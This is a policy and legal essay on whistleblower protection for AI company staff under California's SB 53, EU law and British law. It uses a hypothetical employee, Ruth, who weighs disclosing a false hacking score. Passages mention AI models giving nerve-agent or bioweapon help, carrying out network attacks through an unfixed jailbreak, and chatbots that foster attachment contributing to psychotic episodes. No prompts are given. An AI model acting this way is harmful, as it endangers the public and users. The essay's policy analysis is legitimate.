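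Choosing the regulator is difficult for AI because Britain has no equivalent of the AI Office. The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about dangers to the public from work activities, which might include a dangerous model. Members of the House of Commons can receive reports on any subject that another prescribed person covers. This is an advantage over SB 53, which leaves it unclear whether telling a member of Congress is protected.

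To tell a journalist, she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. A paid interview could cost her the protection. She must also fit one of these cases:

- She has already told her employer or a regulator substantially the same thing.
- She reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for reporting internally or to a regulator.
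- No regulator covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

If the problem is "exceptionally serious", she can go to the press without fitting any of the three, though the other tests still apply. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally also required good faith. Parliament dropped that condition in 2013, and a tribunal can now only reduce her compensation, by up to a quarter, if she acted in bad faith. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would surely count as exceptionally serious. But a tribunal must consider whom she told, and might think it unreasonable to give a reporter attack instructions that a regulator could have handled safely.

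Protect's *43J*, a video from the British whistleblowing charity, warns that section 43J is "not a magic bullet", because winning protection for a disclosure to the media is much harder. A worker's NDA still applies to every disclosure that fails these tests, though she might conclude otherwise if she read only section 43J.

### Is DeepMind's lifetime clause valid?

The clause that Google DeepMind's London staff are protesting against bans criticism of the company for life. Wilkins noted doubts about whether Google could lawfully use it. Section 43J makes it partly void, so Google could not use it to stop a current or former employee from telling a regulator that a model endangers people, or from telling a newspaper if she met the stricter tests.

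The rest of the clause still applies, and it restricts what staff most often want to say. A protected disclosure has to convey information, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal held that this requires enough specific facts to tend to show one of the listed problems. "Our model gave a tester working instructions for a nerve agent" would qualify, but "Google is moving too fast" probably would not. A former employee who said the latter in an interview would have to rely on Google's assurance that it does not enforce the clause against people who have left.

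Sofia Liguori's criticism of Google's military work falls between these examples. She could argue that the work endangers people abroad, but moral disapproval alone would not be enough. She would need facts to support that claim and a justification for making it publicly.

The EU directive does not apply in London, because Britain left the EU before member states had to adopt it. The same clause could not stop a DeepMind researcher in Paris from reporting a breach of the AI Act, but it might still restrict her from voicing opinions, subject to French employment law.

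The clause illustrates a weakness in both systems. They cancel a term only to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure. The employer can therefore leave the sweeping wording in the contract, and the employee has to work out which parts still bind her. America's SEC can fine a company for such wording even if the company never enforces it. The EU's penalties for hindering reports might have a similar effect, but section 43J carries no fine.

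### Burnham's limits on NDAs

On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced "strict limits on when NDAs can be used". *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the limits as a way to stop employers from silencing victims to protect perpetrators. Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat MP who had raised the subject with Burnham in Parliament a week earlier, wrote in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (2026) that he had brought forward a ban on NDAs that conceal workplace harassment and promised further plans for freelancers in 2027. The reforms take effect in January, according to *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson* (Jones, 2026).

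The ban comes from a law that Parliament had already passed. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that a new section 202A voids any agreement that stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how her employer responded. The government consulted until July 2026 on which agreements to exempt. The ban does not cover AI safety, so it would not help a DeepMind employee who wanted to publish a test result.

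Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta is pursuing in arbitration over her memoir, has called for the government to extend the reform to people inside AI companies. Section 43J already voids terms that block reports of danger, but the extension would go further. Section 202A depends on the subject of the disclosure, so a worker does not have to meet a stricter test because she spoke to a reporter. A version for AI could let a worker describe a dangerous model to anyone without breaking her contract. Parliament would have to decide whether she could also disclose details such as test prompts, a problem that rarely arises with harassment.

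An extension might also come too late to help the DeepMind staff now protesting. They object mainly to contracts they have already signed, and Crossland Solicitors note that the new rules will not apply to existing agreements.

### Ruth in Paris and London

Suppose Ruth, whose employer published a false hacking score, worked in Paris or London instead of California.

| What Ruth does | California | EU | UK |
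|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the false score to an authority | Has protection | Has protection if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Has protection if the matter is within the authority's remit |
| Reports a danger that the company has disclosed honestly | Has protection only for a catastrophic risk | Has protection only if she reasonably suspects a breach, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk | Has protection if she reasonably believes that people are in danger |
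| Tells a newspaper | No protection | Has protection after an unanswered report, in an emergency, or if reporting would probably fail | Has protection if she meets the stricter tests |
| Does any of this as an independent contractor | No protection under SB 53 | Same protection as an employee | Depends on her working arrangements |

In Paris, Ruth could send the AI Office the true score and the email in which two executives chose the false one. Both are necessary to reveal the breach. The training detail is probably unnecessary, since the office can demand technical documents from the company and must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. If the company then dismissed her, a court would presume that her report was the reason unless the company proved otherwise.

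She would be better off in London than in California if the company had published the true score and released the model anyway. It would be enough for her to reasonably believe that the model could shut down one hospital and endanger its patients. She would not have to identify a broken rule or predict 50 casualties. If she were dismissed, a tribunal could award her unlimited compensation, but she would usually have to pay her own lawyers, whereas a Californian court can make the company pay them.

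California protects an employee who tells an official about a false safety score about as well as Europe does. She would be better protected in Europe if she were a contractor or wanted to go to the press, and in Britain if the model threatened only a few people and nobody had broken a law.

She could write to the AI Office in Brussels from San Francisco, but AIWI points out that a Californian employee who uses the office's channel gets no EU protection from retaliation. Neither SB 53 nor the American trade secret immunity covers reports to foreign regulators. If she included the training detail in her message, her employer could sue her for disclosing a trade secret.

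## Should the law protect public warnings about dangers that break no law?

European and British law can protect an employee who takes a safety warning to a newspaper. No American statute protects an AI company's employee who does so, and some former AI staff want that to change. The broadest version of this change would void any contract term that stopped someone from warning anyone about a serious danger, even one that breaks no law.

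The argument for protecting such warnings is that insiders see dangers first, many of those dangers are legal, and officials may be unable or unwilling to act on a report. On this view, a contract should not stop an insider from warning the people at risk.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies, not legislators, for four promises. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Saunders, one of the signatories, explained what kind of information each promise would cover in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

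| Request | What the company would promise | Information covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking vested equity | Opinions and public facts |
| 2 | To provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to the concern |
| 3 | To let staff raise concerns with the public as well, if they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same, without trade secrets and other intellectual property |
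| 4 | Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern |

The third request depends on what counts as a trade secret. Saunders defines the term more narrowly than the law does, as information about how a company's systems work that would help another organisation copy them. Under that definition, an employee could reveal that managers had openly dismissed a risk, because a rival would learn nothing about the technology.

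The fourth request has no exception for trade secrets, but the signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until a company created such a process, its staff would be free to go public. Saunders gives the example of an employee who reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days her company has to respond, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. He would not defend someone who ignored the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property.

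SB 53 now requires large developers in California to provide an anonymous internal channel but does not connect that channel to an independent organisation, so staff could still argue that their company lacks an adequate process by the letter's standard.

*The Open Letter*, by CASMI, a machine intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for focusing on NDAs instead of describing the dangers. More detail would have made their letter more persuasive, but signatories still bound by confidentiality clauses could not safely have provided it.

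### Do insiders see dangers first?

Insiders usually have the earliest evidence. When SB 53 came before the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), its supporters argued that AI researchers and engineers would "likely be the first to know" if a product seriously endangered the public. The committee's analysis added that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without inside information.

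The first person to see a danger can still misjudge it. A tester who watches a model help with an attack may not know that another team has already built a filter to stop it. Others may have a grievance, and Saunders himself imagines an employee who uses a public update on safety work to complain about her manager.

Most proposals deal with this through a "reasonable belief" test. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines it as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. The test excludes invented claims but protects honest mistakes, which do more damage in public than in private. An official can demand the rest of the evidence before acting on a mistaken report. A journalist can only ask for it, the company may refuse, and a false alarm can drive away customers before anyone corrects it. Insiders' early knowledge of a danger is therefore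 a better argument for letting them report it to officials than for letting them publish it.

### How many dangers are still legal?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives a clear example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which it wrote while SB 53 was still a bill. Suppose tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway. LawAI thinks the law should obviously protect an employee who tells the government through the proper channels, even if the company has broken no law.

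SB 53 now covers that case for safety staff, but it leaves out smaller dangers. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt gives the example of chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who knew of this early, because the harm would not have met its threshold for a catastrophe. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her if Congress passed it.

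A sceptic could answer that elected legislators should decide which risks are acceptable, and that if a serious danger is legal, the remedy is to ban it. New safety rules would help whistleblowers. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI #8* that even a rule that is hard to enforce gives staff something they may report. But legislatures take years to pass such rules, while developers release new models every few months.

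Lawmakers have also protected reports of dangers that break no law in other industries. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite a federal law that protects railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" and an Illinois law that covers employees in every industry. Such protection therefore has precedent, and the dispute is mainly about who may receive the report.

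### Would officials act on a report?

An official may believe a warning and still be unable to stop a release. LawAI found that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and that California's emergency office lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Officials may also not want safety findings published. The Trump administration reportedly told the government's own AI testers to stop publishing their reviews.

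Publicity can change a company's behavior without legal force. OpenAI began releasing former staff from its non-disparagement clauses within days of press reports about them, though no regulator had ordered it to. A company might resist longer if a warning threatened a major product rather than its exit agreements.

An alternative to publicity is a better confidential channel. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for sharing reports and acting on them. Companies would worry less about leaks, and employees would have more reason to expect someone to use their reports. Ganz and Koch would also require the agency to have access to technical experts and to reply by fixed deadlines. They say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the fear that nothing will happen.

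These changes would reduce the need for public warnings. But a hotline's operators could not delay a dangerous release unless Congress or a state legislature separately gave them that power. Until that happens, the case for protecting public warnings as a fallback remains strong.

### What could a public warning damage?

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights just by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would have less reason to pay for research. But nobody needs to publish weights to explain a danger, so a law could exclude disclosures of weights without weakening any warning. Training methods are harder to exclude, because a method is sometimes the source of the danger. Even then, an employee can usually tell the public what the model can do without explaining how the company built it.

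LawAI also worries that details of a dangerous ability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. This is a better reason to restrict publication than lost profits, because the harm would fall on the public the warning was supposed to protect.

Public disclosure might also make people inside the companies less frank. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supported whistleblower protection in some form but thought the "Right to Warn" letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He wrote that companies had let staff discuss AI risk in public as long as the staff didn't reveal confidential information. If safety researchers broke that trust, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

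Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, though she and Achiam both had only personal experience to draw on. She said colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of planned launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but Achiam also worried about what happens when someone loses the internal argument and goes to the press.

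Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's staff were as free to speak as Achiam suggested. He quoted Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding the evaluator METR. She wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share honest criticism with more than a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality agreements and informal pressure, such as a company losing interest in working with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

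A statute could remove the contractual threat that Barnes describes, but it could hardly make a company include someone in its meetings. If companies trusted their staff less, they could therefore shut out safety researchers who never leak anything. Katyal saw a similar risk that companies would show their algorithms only to loyal employees. However, companies already have some reason to be wary, because existing law lets staff report some dangers to officials. Nobody has measured how much a right to go public would add to that caution.

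### What did companies tell legislators?

In a July 2024 letter to a California Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) said that whistleblower protections "make sense", but that those in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, were too broad. It feared "spurious" claims that would leak intellectual property or disrupt companies over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk.

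The bill let staff report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic was therefore worried that even reports to officials could lead to leaks. Its argument would be much stronger against a law that protected disclosures to newspapers.

Anthropic wanted to limit the protection to reports that a company had made false statements about its safety protocol or had failed to follow it. Each company would have decided what its own protocol said. When California's expert panel later appeared to suggest protecting only reports of risky conduct that broke company policy, Bullock and Arnold replied that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Their criticism also applies to much of Anthropic's proposal, because a company could have limited what its staff were protected for reporting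 by putting few commitments in its protocol.

Anthropic also asked legislators to remove contractors from the bill, saying that the wording seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. That objection is reasonable for food vendors but much weaker for an outside specialist who tests a model for weapons knowledge. LawAI wanted to protect such specialists because they are well placed to notice new risks.

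By August 2024 legislators had amended SB 1047, but not its whistleblower section. In a letter to Newsom that month, Anthropic still called the protections "overly expansive" and open to abuse, but thought the burden would probably be manageable and that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which protects reports of some dangers that break no law. It thus accepted protection for reports on a broader range of subjects than it had proposed in 2024, although SB 53 covers fewer people than SB 1047 would have.

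Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed removing contractors from the bill among the changes legislators had made in response to opposition.

### Testing the compromises

Suppose Ruth now works for a developer whose revenue is too small for SB 53 to require it to publish test results. The company has said nothing about hacking, so nobody has lied. Ruth knows that its new model broke into a simulated network in 35 per cent of attempts. She also knows a jailbreak, a set of prompts that makes the released model carry out such attacks for anyone who asks. The company has not fixed it.

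The table shows how five possible laws would treat her if she published either one.

| What the law protects | Ruth publishes the score | Ruth publishes the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government only | No protection | No protection |
| Publication after officials or the company fail to act, or in an emergency | Protection if she meets a condition | The same, unless the law excludes dangerous details |
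| Any disclosure based on a reasonable belief in a serious danger | Protection | Protection |
| Any warning that reveals no trade secret, narrowly defined | Protection | Probably protection |
| Opinions, but no confidential or technical detail | No protection | No protection |

**Government-only disclosure.** LawAI suggests protecting anyone who believes in good faith that she is reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, and barring companies from using contracts to waive that protection. If companies feared for their trade secrets, the law could limit protection to reports made to a secure government office. Officials could then confirm that the jailbreak works and press the developer to fix it without informing criminals. This limit would work less well for the score, because customers could use the number to decide how carefully to protect their networks, and an attacker would learn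 very little from it.

**Going public after inaction.** Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding a right to warn the public to the federal bill of that name. An employee could go public if nobody had taken adequate action on her report within a reasonable time, or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, that a report would be futile, or that it would lead to retaliation or evidence being hidden. Classified information would stay secret. They argue that under existing law, people must either use channels that may not work or lose all protection. They also present public warnings as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely if staff could raise the alarm when something went wrong.

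Ganz and Koch, two of the proposal's four authors, gave the opposite advice in the same month. They acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in grave cases, but do not recommend that protection for the United States because it would be "unprecedented" there. They give no other reason, so their advice looks more like a judgement about what American legislators would accept than an objection to the idea.

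Federal law already protects government employees who disclose public dangers, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling overnight missions despite a warning about hijackings. The agency reversed the decision after an outcry, but later dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour under this law. If Congress extended the protection to employees of private companies, trade secrets would raise a problem that was absent from MacLean's case.

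Escalation works well for Ruth's score, because customers would still need the warning if a government office ignored her report. With the jailbreak, however, she would gain the right to publish it because nobody had fixed it, which is when publication would do the most harm. The law would need to let her say that an unfixed jailbreak exists while forbidding her to publish the prompts.

**A reasonable belief test** settles how sure Ruth must be, but not whom she may tell or how much. Used alone, it could favour the more harmful disclosure, because a working jailbreak is excellent proof that the model is dangerous, while experts could dispute what success on a simulated network means. The test is useful only in a law that also limits what she may publish.

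**A narrow definition of trade secrets.** A law could adopt something like Saunders's definition and protect every warning that would not help a rival copy the technology. Ruth could then publish the score while her employer's training methods stayed secret. But she could probably publish the jailbreak too, since it would not help anyone build a model. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* that good drafting can avoid trade secret violations. That would reassure companies, but it would not address information that is dangerous and has no commercial value.

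This compromise also faces legal obstacles. A state cannot narrow the federal definition of a trade secret, and a company might demand compensation if its secrets were published, using the same property argument that xAI makes about training data.

**Opinions without technical detail.** Achiam would have accepted a request limited to discussing risk "without confidential material". Ruth could tell a newspaper that she thinks the model is too dangerous to sell, but she could not reveal the score or the jailbreak. Readers would have to decide whether to believe her without seeing her evidence, and the company could answer that its tests were satisfactory. Still, protecting opinions makes sense as a minimum, because it would reveal no company secrets and would override lifetime bans on criticism like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements.

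Mowshowitz supports the letter's first three requests but thinks the fourth goes too far, because people who break confidentiality should be very sure they are right and should accept the consequences. But he considers it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. In the invented figures for Ruth, a ban on lawsuits would reduce her expected costs from $305,000 to the $200,000 she expects to lose from being dismissed. That remaining loss might deter a careless leak, but it could also deter a justified warning.

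Saunders suggests that an independent organisation could warn the public without publishing evidence. It would receive confidential concerns and have a duty to protect them. It could then announce that it had received several serious reports about a company and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. People would have more reason to believe it than a single unnamed employee. It would need enough expertise to judge the reports and enough independence to criticise the companies.

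These ideas work better together. A law could protect Ruth's opinions in all cases and let her publish the score if a government office failed to act on it. She could give the jailbreak only to officials or an approved independent organisation. The law would treat the score and the jailbreak differently because of the harm that disclosing each could do, whether or not either was a trade secret.

Legislators would still have to define a failure to act. Suppose the office replied on the twenty-ninth day that it was looking into the matter, and the developer released a more capable model the following week. Under a "reasonable time" rule, Ruth would have to guess whether a judge would think she had waited long enough. With a fixed deadline, such as Saunders's 30 days or the three months that EU law normally allows, she would know before she spoke. But a fixed deadline would need an exception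 for emergencies, and she would have to predict what a court would count as one.
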